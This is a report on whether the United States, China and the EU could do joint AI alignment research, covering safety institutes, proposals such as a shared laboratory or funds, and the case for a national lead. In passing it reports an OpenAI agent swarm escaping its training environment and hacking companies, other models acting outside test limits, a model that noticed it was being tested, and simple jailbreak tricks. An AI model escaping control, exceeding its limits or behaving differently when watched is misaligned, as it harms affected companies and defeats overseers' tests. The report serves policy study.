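# Joint AI alignment research between rival powers: precedents, designs and barriers

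## What joint alignment research between rivals means

Joint AI alignment research is safety work in which rival states collaborate on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. The rivals in this report are the United States and China, home to the leading AI developers. The European Union is a third party, allied with the United States but with its own AI law and regulator. Proposals range from exchanging written test procedures to building a shared laboratory with its own computers, and a person can reasonably favour the modest proposals while rejecting the ambitious ones.

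### Alignment, red-teaming and evaluation

Systems such as ChatGPT learn their behaviour from huge amounts of data rather than from written rules, and nobody can reliably tell from the finished system how it will act in a new situation. Alignment researchers try to make this behaviour easier to specify and predict. In one common technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a model and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer then adjusts the first model until its answers score well with the second.

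Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model more likely to do what its users want, which also makes it a better product. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) therefore cites it as an example of safety research that also improves performance. Such a gain in what AI systems can do is called a capability spillover, and it matters a good deal if the research partner is also a competitor.

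Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave, to find its weaknesses before others do. A tester might ask a chatbot how to make a nerve agent and, if it refuses, ask again while posing as a chemistry teacher or split the request into harmless-looking steps. If a trick works, the tester tells the developer, who can retrain the model or add a filter. Until the developer does so, the finding is as useful to an attacker as to a defender.

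An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies such tests, gives the example of an AI agent booking a flight. An agent plans and carries out many steps without a person prompting each one. Older tests checked only whether the final booking was correct, so an agent could pass despite making a serious mistake along the way. Only a record of every step would show the mistake.

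Other evaluations measure whether a model could help someone build a chemical or biological weapon. Testers need elicitation methods, which draw out the best performance a model is capable of, because a low score can mean either that the model is harmless or that the test was inadequate. They also need to know what real weapons work involves, and governments guard that knowledge.

What a tester can do also depends on who holds the model. A model consists mainly of its parameters, or weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. The strongest American frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and outsiders can only send questions and read the replies. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Some American companies release such models, but doing so is a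 larger part of Chinese developers' strategy. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to AI Central's *China Plants The Flag*, Moonshot described it as the largest open-weight system anyone had built.

Access to models is unequal. In April 2026, a testing centre at NIST, the US standards agency, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro without needing DeepSeek's permission, because the model's weights are public. Chinese testers cannot get the weights of closed American models and can only prompt them from outside, if they can reach them at all. American researchers therefore already have some of what a joint programme would offer them.

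### The parties and their institutions

The United States and China treat AI as a contest, and their official bodies say so. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed tracking strategic competition with China on AI and protecting American AI from adversaries among the focus areas of its testing centre. That centre would be the natural American participant in joint research.

The Biden administration founded the small office now called CAISSI as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes as a pivot away from "safety". By November 2026 it had a third name, which uses "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI. According to its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and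 Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the office makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, focusing on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. It assesses both American systems and those of "adversaries", and checks them for backdoors, which are hidden ways to make a system do something its user does not expect.

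Under such agreements, companies often give the centre versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that its staff can see the models' underlying capabilities. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. But its position in Washington is weak. The Associated Press reported in November that it had a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent head, and that officials had asked its staff to report informally to the White House. It had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, though it still issues guidance. On 24 November it asked for public comment on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for super intelligence and "uplift"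 is the extra ability a model gives its user.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does similar work with more money. The Associated Press puts its budget at about eight times that of the American centre. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, written before the latest renaming, puts it at almost six times, with more than three times the staff. Britain is not one of the three powers and has left the EU, but AISI has an agreement with the American centre to share research and testing, and Washington has more practice working with it than with any other partner. Transformer notes that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found and none from the American centre. AISI has no direct regulatory powers, so developers cooperate with it voluntarily.

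The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The Commission can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model and impose fines, and none of the other bodies described here has legal powers of this kind. In joint research, the Office can obtain information that a voluntary partner might never see, but a company may hesitate to share newly found failures in its model with an authority that can fine it. There is also friction with Washington. One of CAISI's official duties is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which could easily cover the AI Act.

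China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025 alongside an AI summit in Paris. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), the fullest account of the association, draws on dozens of interviews and describes a network of existing institutions centred on Tsinghua University in Beijing. As of June 2025, its main job was to represent China in international discussions and advise the government. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The association's leaders say it has the government's support. Singer and colleagues find this credible but could not establish its exact relationship with the government.

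CnAISDA does not test frontier models itself, but several of its members do, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Singer and colleagues call the quality of some of that work unclear. An American or British testing team looking for a Chinese counterpart would therefore probably find the diplomats at CnAISDA and the engineers at its member institutions.

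### Four depths of joint work

Bucknall and colleagues divide cooperation into two kinds. In coordination, parties acknowledge shared views or agree on common goals, which they then pursue independently. The authors' example is the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, in which ministers from 27 countries and the EU reaffirmed a shared intent to steer AI towards beneficial uses; the statement set up no joint effort to act on it. In collaboration, parties carry out a task together, as the American and British institutes did when they ran a joint safety test of a model. (Other scholars use these words differently, as the paper itself notes.)

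The dispute depends on what exactly passes from one country to another, so a scale of four depths separates the cases better than two categories do.

The shallowest is *exchanging documents*. The parties send each other test procedures, incident reports or safety frameworks, which are developers' written rules for judging and handling dangerous capabilities. Each side can leave out whatever it likes. The US-China talks of 2026 aim at this depth. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that he expects the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

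In *parallel testing*, the parties agree on a set of tests, run them separately on their own models and computers, and compare whatever results each is willing to share. This requires common definitions and common software, such as Inspect, which the British institute built, or Moonshot, from Singapore (no relation to the Chinese company). An international network of AI safety institutes used both in a pilot exercise, and Bucknall and colleagues judge that general test frameworks like these probably reveal nothing sensitive about national infrastructure. The main weakness is that neither side sees the other run the tests, so a government could report a reassuring result after little or no effort at elicitation. Catching this requires verification, which means checking whether another party's claim about its AI systems or computers is true.

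*Joint testing* removes part of the doubt because staff from both sides plan the tests together, put the same questions to the same model and see the same answers. But each side also sees how the other works, including its methods for breaking through safeguards, which may be more valuable to a rival than the score. A joint test of an open-weight model exposes no weights that weren't already public, while a joint test of a closed frontier model requires a company, and very likely a government, to give a competitor's experts access to it.

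The deepest form is *sharing models, computers or staff*. One party might give another the weights of an unreleased model or a version without safeguards, or both might send researchers to a common laboratory. American developers already give their own government models with reduced safeguards. Bucknall and colleagues warn that when rivals share resources, a partner could use computers meant for safety experiments to develop harmful systems, or plant a backdoor in jointly built tools.

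Exchanging documents and parallel testing are coordination in the paper's sense, and the two deeper forms are collaboration. But the depth of cooperation is only a rough guide to its danger. One page describing an unfixed weakness in a widely used model, or the details of a bioweapons evaluation, could reveal more sensitive information than a month of joint testing on a model that anyone can download.

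### Is there a platform for all three powers?

As of late November 2026, the United States, China and the EU appear to have no standing platform for joint alignment research. The closest arrangements either leave out at least one of the three or do something other than research.

The network behind the pilot exercise is the best developed of them. It began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU among its founding members, and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China was not a founding member, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) interprets the creation of CnAISDA as a bid to take part in the network.

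China has meanwhile created its own international AI body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 countries founded in July 2026 and which has its headquarters in Shanghai. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan among the members. According to AI Central, no major Western democracy joined. The organisation emphasises access to AI for developing countries, and there is little sign so far of technical safety research.

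The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which the British government organised and first published in interim form in May 2024, does include all three powers. It drew on 30 countries, including the United States and China, along with the EU and the United Nations. Its contributors summarise existing research and do not test models together, so it belongs at the shallow end of the scale.

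Individual scientists have cooperated more than their governments have. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries, and that since 2017 China has supplied more foreign co-authors of American AI safety papers than any other country. Most American AI safety papers still have no foreign co-author. Co-authors also normally publish their work openly, so co-authorship is a poor model for research on unreleased systems or unfixed weaknesses.

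### What divides the views

Whether rivals should do joint alignment research depends first on what they would give away by sharing it. Some safety techniques would mostly help a rival avoid an accident that would harm everybody, while others would help it build a stronger model. People who accept this distinction can still disagree about which techniques belong in which group.

There is also disagreement about the Cold War precedent. American and Soviet scientists worked together on methods for verifying nuclear agreements, and advocates of joint AI research often begin their case with this work. But governments owned the nuclear weapons, whereas private companies build most frontier models, and anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them in full. Given these differences, it is unclear how much of the Cold War experience applies to AI.

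One hope is that technical design could substitute for trust by letting one party test a model without being able to read or steal it. Some of this work is under way for domestic purposes. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the American centre partnered with OpenMined, a nonprofit, to develop ways of evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential. A method that satisfies a company and its own government might still fail against a foreign state determined to cheat.

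Finally, the governments would have to allow joint research. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that President Trump has made clear he does not want the United States to share its technological lead with China. The experts VOA interviewed in autumn 2026 thought the two countries might agree to warn each other of dangerous incidents but did not expect talks on technological cooperation.

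## The case for working together, through a shared institution or a narrow exchange

Most people who want the United States and China to work together on AI safety argue that each country has an interest in the safety of the other's systems, because an AI accident or an attack using AI can do damage far from the country that built the system. They disagree about how closely the two countries should cooperate. Some want a permanent institution, such as a laboratory or a research fund. Others would keep models and methods at home and exchange only information that a rival could do little harm with, such as definitions of risk and standards for tests.

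Events in 2026 gave the shared claim some support, because American and Chinese developers had the same kind of trouble with their models within months of each other. In July, a swarm of OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists this alongside later cases in which Google's Gemini and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, acted outside the intended limits of safety tests.

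### A joint laboratory

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four international bodies that could help govern AI, including an AI Safety Project that would do technical research. Several of the paper's authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so the proposal comes partly from inside the industry.

They first argue that companies and countries are tempted to spend too little on safety research because it is a public good. A method for making AI more reliable helps everyone, including those who did not pay for it. National rules cannot fully protect a country, because people use AI products across borders and an accident abroad can hurt people at home. A large common project would bring together powerful computers, engineers and advanced models. The authors expect this to attract scientists who would otherwise work on something else,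 and to help results spread faster among them. They model the project on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and ITER, the fusion reactor that 35 countries are building in France.

Ho and colleagues expect the American and British governments to lead the project with AI companies and civil society groups, because perceptions of AI risk vary around the world. They do not name China as a founder. They want broad membership in the long run, so that developers everywhere recognise and use the results. Members would fund the project collectively, though the paper gives no total cost or formula for dividing it. The project would get its models through agreements with the leading developers and publish its safety findings for anyone to use. Members could jointly own commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply, which would give countries a reason to join.

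This plan is incomplete as a basis for research between rivals. If the United States and Britain set up the laboratory first, China would later be joining an institution whose rules its competitor had written. A Chinese government that cares about its standing might well refuse, and an American government that had kept China out at the start would need a reason to let it in.

### Would it have the right people and models?

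Ho and colleagues raise two objections to their own idea. One is that a joint laboratory could draw safety researchers away from the companies that build frontier models. These researchers may do their best work alongside the people training a system, where they can see how it is made, and developers need some safety expertise in-house. Ho and colleagues reply that researchers could hold posts in both places, or advise the project while staying at their company. They also think the problem may shrink if everyday safety work becomes routine and separate from research and development.

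Joint posts are a reasonable answer for a laboratory that Americans share with the British, but a much weaker one for a laboratory that includes engineers from Alibaba. OpenAI's security staff would worry about a researcher who spends half the week on an unreleased OpenAI model and the other half working with Chinese colleagues.

The other objection is that developers may refuse to hand over their models. Researchers with access could copy the weights, or learn enough about the design and training to build something similar. They could also train an imitation on the model's answers, without access to the weights. A company's business depends on preventing such copying, and a leak could also spread dangerous capabilities.

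Ho and colleagues suggest restricting membership, dividing information so that no one sees all of it, and reviewing work internally. They add that the access researchers need depends on the work. Researchers can develop evaluations and red-teaming methods by sending a model questions and reading its replies. Mechanistic interpretability, which studies a model's internal calculations to work out what it is doing, requires the weights but may not require the newest model.

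That last reply has become stronger since 2023. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, puts open-weight models between 3 and 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. A joint team could therefore study the internal workings of a nearly current model without a company's permission.

However, some of the most worrying behaviour appears in the newest systems. The same agenda reports that when Apollo Research, a testing organisation, examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that its tests could not give reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned. A laboratory that always works on last year's models may learn about such problems late. Restricting membership, the most obvious protection against leaks, would probably mean leaving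 out China. Ho and colleagues leave open whether a joint project is the best way to do this research.

### One laboratory and a ban on the rest

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) makes the far more drastic proposal that a single international body should have the sole right to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person. The paper argues that testing a finished system comes too late, because an advanced system might quickly gain dangerous abilities during training. It concludes that someone must watch the training and be able to stop it, and that this isn't possible while many companies train such systems at once.

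A treaty would create the body. Powerful states such as the United States and China could champion it with a first group of supporting countries, and they would have to promise early on that every other country could join. Members would ban training runs above a set amount of computation anywhere outside the body. The paper suggests a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, with a lower threshold above which national authorities would supervise the work. Companies that rent out computers would have to block runs above the limit, and member states would check on one another. Members would also restrict exports of AI chips to countries that did not join or broke the rules.

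The paper proposes limiting computation because chips are easier to track than ideas. It concedes that as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation, the limit has to come down, and the ban covers more and more ordinary work.

MAGIC would build its own frontier models, so it would not need to ask companies for theirs. Its staff would start with systems at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and try to make them provably safe before building anything stronger. Member states would support the work collectively, though the paper gives little detail on how they would split the cost. The staff would pass background checks, work in separate groups and face prison for revealing secrets. Singapore is one possible location because it has good relations with both Washington and Beijing.

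The members would share the benefits, such as new medicines, much more freely than the research. Hausenloy and colleagues give a good reason. Suppose the laboratory finds a way to get the same performance from a smaller model that is easier to understand. If the method leaks, a developer could apply it to the largest models and make them much more capable. The laboratory would therefore have to vet its findings before sharing them with outsiders, including researchers from member countries. China could belong to MAGIC, obey the ban and still not see most of the safety research.

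*Taking control* (2023) restates the plan and describes MAGIC as the world's "unified AGI safety project". MAGIC would hire researchers from many countries to study how to control powerful systems, and the worldwide limit on computation would mean they didn't have to race anyone. The plan removes the conflict between safety research and competition by abolishing the competition. Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether governments could ever agree to that. They also concede that gathering the research in one place could slow it down, and they mention a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative, though this would be less secure.

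### Money without a laboratory

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading scientists from China and the West, produced a third proposal, which requires neither a shared building nor a ban. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the hosts' account of the September 2024 meeting in Venice, lists the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among the participants. Former heads of state joined for the later part. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels compares the meeting to the 1955 manifesto in which Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell asked scientists from East and West to warn the world about nuclear weapons. This flattering comparison comes from an insider, since Gardels co-founded the institute that helped host the meeting.

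IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asks states to treat AI safety as an area of technical cooperation, "distinct from broader geostrategic competition". It gives three reasons: AI might soon match or surpass human intelligence, people could lose control of it, and the science needed to prevent this does not yet exist.

The participants propose a series of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds. States, philanthropists and companies would contribute, and the funds would grow to a "significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development. The participants give no percentage, but even a small one would far exceed the $10 million a year that the American testing centre receives. Independent researchers around the world would do the research. The wide range of funders is meant to keep any single government or company from controlling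 the results.

The statement has no provision for giving researchers who receive the funds access to models. The participants also ask governments to require developers to open their staff, systems and records to independent auditors, but this would help the funded researchers only if they could also act as auditors. The participants do not settle who would own the results or which findings researchers should keep secret.

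Part of the money would fund verification methods that protect private information. These could let a government check a developer's test results without seeing the model. Later, a government might use them to check another government's claims, such as that it has declared all its large training runs. The participants want scientists from several countries to build these methods and try to break them together, so that all sides can trust them.

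This seems to me the best argument for *joint* research in the three proposals. An American team does not need Chinese colleagues to produce valid findings about why models deceive their users. But a device it builds for checking Chinese data centres is of little use if Chinese engineers suspect a hidden function and have never been able to check for one.

None of the three proposals names the United States, China and the EU together as founders. Neither do plans for a "CERN for AI" in Europe, which would pool money and computers among European countries and their allies, largely so that Europe depends less on American and Chinese companies. Because such a laboratory would be built to help Europe catch up with China, it would be poorly suited to joint research with China.

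### China's official proposals

China's government has also proposed international institutions for AI, but very little of what it proposes is alignment research. One of the thirteen points in its Global AI Governance Action Plan, published in July 2025, concerns safety. That point calls for more research to make AI interpretable, transparent and safe, and for open platforms where countries can share good practice. Most of the plan deals with infrastructure, data, industrial uses and help for developing countries, and it gives the United Nations the central role in AI governance.

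The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), the new body in Shanghai, has similar priorities. Zhou Bo, a research fellow at Tsinghua University, describes China's international work on AI similarly in China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), saying it is largely about developing countries' needs for open-source AI, infrastructure and training. Developed countries may take part too.

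A joint programme could start from the action plan's language on safety, and Chinese officials could cite it as evidence that their government approves. But the plan does not set up a shared laboratory, fund or arrangement for testing models. The preference for the United Nations makes sense for deciding how poorer countries get access to AI, but it is a bad fit for red-team findings, because an unfixed weakness gets more dangerous with every government that learns of it.

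### Exchange where little can leak

People who favour a narrow exchange accept that the rivalry will continue. They do not ask either side to trust the other with a model or to slow down for the other's sake. They argue that some information helps both sides avoid harm while giving neither much of an advantage, and that the two sides need not wait for better relations before sharing it.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is the best-known statement of this view. More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore that April and agreed on a list of research problems. The planning committee included Bengio; Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley; and Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. They took part as individuals and did not commit their employers to anything.

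The document uses "areas of mutual interest" to mean research and information that developers would want to share widely for their own benefit. It compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for large orders but still work together on safety information and standards, because both companies lose business if passengers stop trusting aeroplanes. In AI, these areas include some evaluations, standards for managing risk, methods of verification, and risk thresholds, which are the test results at which a developer must take extra precautions.

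The comparison with aviation works well for standards and thresholds, because a Chinese company that learns what would make an American company delay a release learns little about how to build a better model. It works less well for red-teaming. A red-team finding also helps attackers until the flaw is fixed, whereas an airline cannot use a report about a faulty door to attack its competitor. Boeing and Airbus also answer to regulators that can ground their aircraft, and no regulator has that power over both American and Chinese AI.

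Singapore held a second meeting in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. The 2026 *Singapore Consensus* lists contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and from Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei. It also lists contributors from the EU AI Office, the British, Japanese and Korean institutes, and a research academy under China's industry ministry. So people from all three powers have put their names to one research agenda. The American testing centre is not among the listed affiliations in either year, which is a serious gap in a document meant to influence governments.

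The new agenda goes further than its predecessor in places. One passage suggests that rivals can agree on priorities and share much of what they learn "at little to no competitive cost". Another limits the claim to research outside "areas of sensitive intellectual property". The narrower claim is easier to defend, because the agenda's priorities include harder tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and experiments that retrain open-weight models to cause harm, and a rival could learn a good deal from the details of either. The agenda marks some topics as areas of mutual interest but states that these markings are incomplete, so a reader cannot use the list to decide what is safe to share.

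Agreement among so many contributors shows that experts in rival countries, including some with jobs to lose, find the idea of mutual interest acceptable. It is not separate evidence that the exchange would be harmless, because both editions rely on the work of Bucknall and colleagues for that idea, and Bucknall is himself a contributor to the 2026 edition.

Some Chinese scholars would set similar limits on cooperation. In September 2026 Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank in Beijing, argued for common terms to describe AI risks but ruled out sharing model parameters. Without common terms, one side could say "loss of control" for what the other calls a software fault, and neither could tell whether a warning was serious.

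Sun Chenghao, another Tsinghua researcher whom China Daily interviewed that month, proposed more specific procedures. He wanted the governments to name the departments responsible, agree on which incidents they must report, and hold regular discussions between officials and technical experts. He counted cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control over AI agents among the shared risks, and listed chips, computing power, models and export controls as areas of competition. China Daily is a state newspaper, so his remarks are probably acceptable to Beijing. Only the technical discussions could become joint research, and he did not specify their subject.

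### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026, employees of the leading American AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development, if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Their request overlaps with both positions. The blogger thezvi reprints the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

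The signatories state that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. AI systems would then help to build their successors, and progress might become too fast for people to understand or control the results. Society may therefore need more time. But every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the technical or political tools to coordinate a slowdown. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

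Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had held back. A promise to hold back does not solve this, because each party gains by breaking it. Each needs a way to check whether the other is keeping the promise.

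The letter had much stronger support near the top of the AI companies than among their employees overall. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and both companies endorsed it. According to figures that thezvi quotes, the signatories made up about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's, although the staff numbers come from LinkedIn and are rough.

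The signatories do not agree on what should follow. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes some of their comments on the letter's website. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take and hopes they will not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks slowing down on purpose could do more harm than good, but would rather have a plan than panic. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, would like the developers to agree on something voluntarily before the government steps in.

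The letter does not mention China or call for anyone to share alignment research. I would still place it nearer to the narrow exchange, because it requires no common laboratory and no access to a rival's models. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI and signed the letter, thinks the United States and China would be enough to begin with. His colleague Jason Wolfe wants coordination that each side can verify, though much of the technology for that has yet to be invented. Because the prominent signatories listed by The Decoder all work for American companies and addressed their own government, the letter is good evidence that people inside American laboratories want these tools, but it does not show whether anyone in Beijing wants them.

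### Where the two positions part

These camps overlap. Bengio co-wrote the paper with Ho and colleagues, helped convene the Venice meeting and sits on the Singapore steering committee. Yao and Zhang also took part in both Venice and Singapore. Someone who eventually wants a joint laboratory can still sign a list of research priorities because rivals will accept one this year.

People disagree, though, about whether a shared laboratory is worth its risks. The narrow exchange leaves out some of the most useful research, such as studying the weights of an unreleased model or testing it with its safeguards removed. Supporters of an institution want that work done with far more people and computers than it has now. Those who fear that the race itself will end in disaster, as Hausenloy and colleagues do, accept the risk that a rival gains from a leak. But a laboratory shared with China mainly helps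 China in the view of people who think a catastrophe is unlikely or that their own companies can prevent it. I doubt better laboratory rules could settle this, because the two sides are weighing different dangers.

Time matters as well. thezvi quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Soares complains that even "Pacing the Frontier" is too mild, and that ordinary security measures would be useless once AI systems start improving themselves in earnest. If he is right, building trust over ten years would be too slow.

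People also disagree about whether small exchanges grow into larger ones. The German Marshall Fund hopes that modest talks between the United States and China could prepare the way for more serious coordination. The participants in Venice thought they had already seen this happen: governments met at two summits, signed general principles and then set up AI safety institutes. That is encouraging, but each government set up and controlled its own institute, and did not have to show a rival anything.

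The Singapore meetings are a small test of the idea, with mixed results so far. Between 2025 and 2026 they grew from 11 countries to 13, and the second meeting produced a report on managing the risks of AI agents, using information from leading developers about their own practices. The contributors are evidently willing to say more than they did the first time. After two meetings they had an agenda but still no common budget, experiments or staff, though only a year had passed and nobody designed the meetings to become a laboratory.

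The narrow exchange works because its organisers choose subjects on which neither side would gain much by cheating, and this is a more basic reason to be careful about expecting it to grow. If both sides behave well, each learns that the other does so when it has little to gain from cheating. They learn much less about how the other would behave if the exchange involved a frontier model.

Verification research may be a way round this. The Venice statement proposed funds for it, and the tools that the American employees want would depend on it. The 2026 *Singapore Consensus* lists hardware that companies or states could use to prove they are keeping a promise without revealing proprietary information. Scientists from both countries could begin with open-weight models and ordinary chips, where there is little to steal. If the methods worked, each side could check the other's conduct in the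 next exchange instead of relying on its good behaviour in the last one.

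## The case for keeping research national or among allies

Most people who want to keep alignment research at home, or share it only with allies, accept that the safety of China's AI matters to their own countries. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, probably the best-known defender of the American lead in AI, wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety. The dispute is mostly about how far ahead the United States should be first, what China would gain from the work, and whether friendlier countries could do it sooner.

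### Using a lead to buy time

The older argument for a lead was that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. This belief was part of the reason the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Amodei values a lead for the time it provides. A developer a year ahead can use part of that year to test and repair its models without falling behind.

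In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks developers to improve their models more slowly, without halting training. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and he believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. He changed his mind because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. He fears that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet.

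Under his plan, companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, as Anthropic has already promised to do. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explains that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over China, because beyond that Chinese projects could overtake them. He expects those projects to take alignment risks that American companies avoid. He thinks that even if nothing went wrong, China could then dominate democracies militarily. He therefore wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to stop the theft of model weights. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he believes such measures could widen the American lead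 over the next three to five years.

Amodei also writes that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", which ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) quotes alongside his call for chip controls. Kumari lists the forms of cooperation he considers, which range from a ban on certain dangerous uses, through tests for acute risks and a global standards body, to limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Any agreement would need to have strong verification or be narrow enough that cheating could not bring a decisive military advantage. In his November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei again asks for coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls" and applauds the new hotline for AI incidents.

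His company, Anthropic, had made a stronger claim in May. Its paper *2028* (2026) sets out how the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. The company argues that in a close race, developers rush out models without proper tests and governments hesitate to regulate. It supports safety talks with Chinese experts but expects them to go best when the United States is far ahead, because a large lead brings influence.

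Anthropic has an obvious interest here. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company is winning the race Amodei wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. That doesn't make Amodei wrong, but it is a reason to check his figures, which leave little margin. In May Anthropic estimated the American lead at "at least several months". Amodei would like a year or two. The measures meant to widen the lead would take years to have their full effect, while the swarm he fears may be less than a year away. If the United States can slow down only by the length of its lead, it can't get the time he wants on its own.

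A domestic slowdown might extend the available time a little. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that it would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. The paper proposes then trying to widen the domestic rules into an international agreement.

### What a lead does not protect against

An American lead does not make Chinese systems safer, and Anthropic itself points to some of the best evidence that they need to be safer. It cites an American government test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 also refused requests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons far less often than American frontier models did.

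Anthropic gives these results as a reason to stay ahead. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, draw the opposite conclusion from the Kimi K2.5 test, arguing that the United States would benefit from developing safety practices together with China. They repeat a warning by two other scholars that a cyberattack that shut down much of China's manufacturing would affect the world much as COVID did. Chinese models are also used outside China. Chinese open models made up 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face last year, according to a figure Kumari takes from Fortune, and DoorDash and Airbnb are among the American companies experimenting with them.

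Defenders of a national lead in AI reasonably argue that a weaker model can usually do less damage, and that the country that gets a dangerous capability first can use it to prepare. When Anthropic gave selected partners early access to its Mythos Preview model, the Firefox browser's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Those fixes protect users against both Chinese hackers and a runaway American agent.

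But the preparation may never be finished. Julian Gewirtz, who handled China policy at Biden's National Security Council, argues in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that vulnerability grows with capability, so neither country can become so dominant that safety stops mattering.

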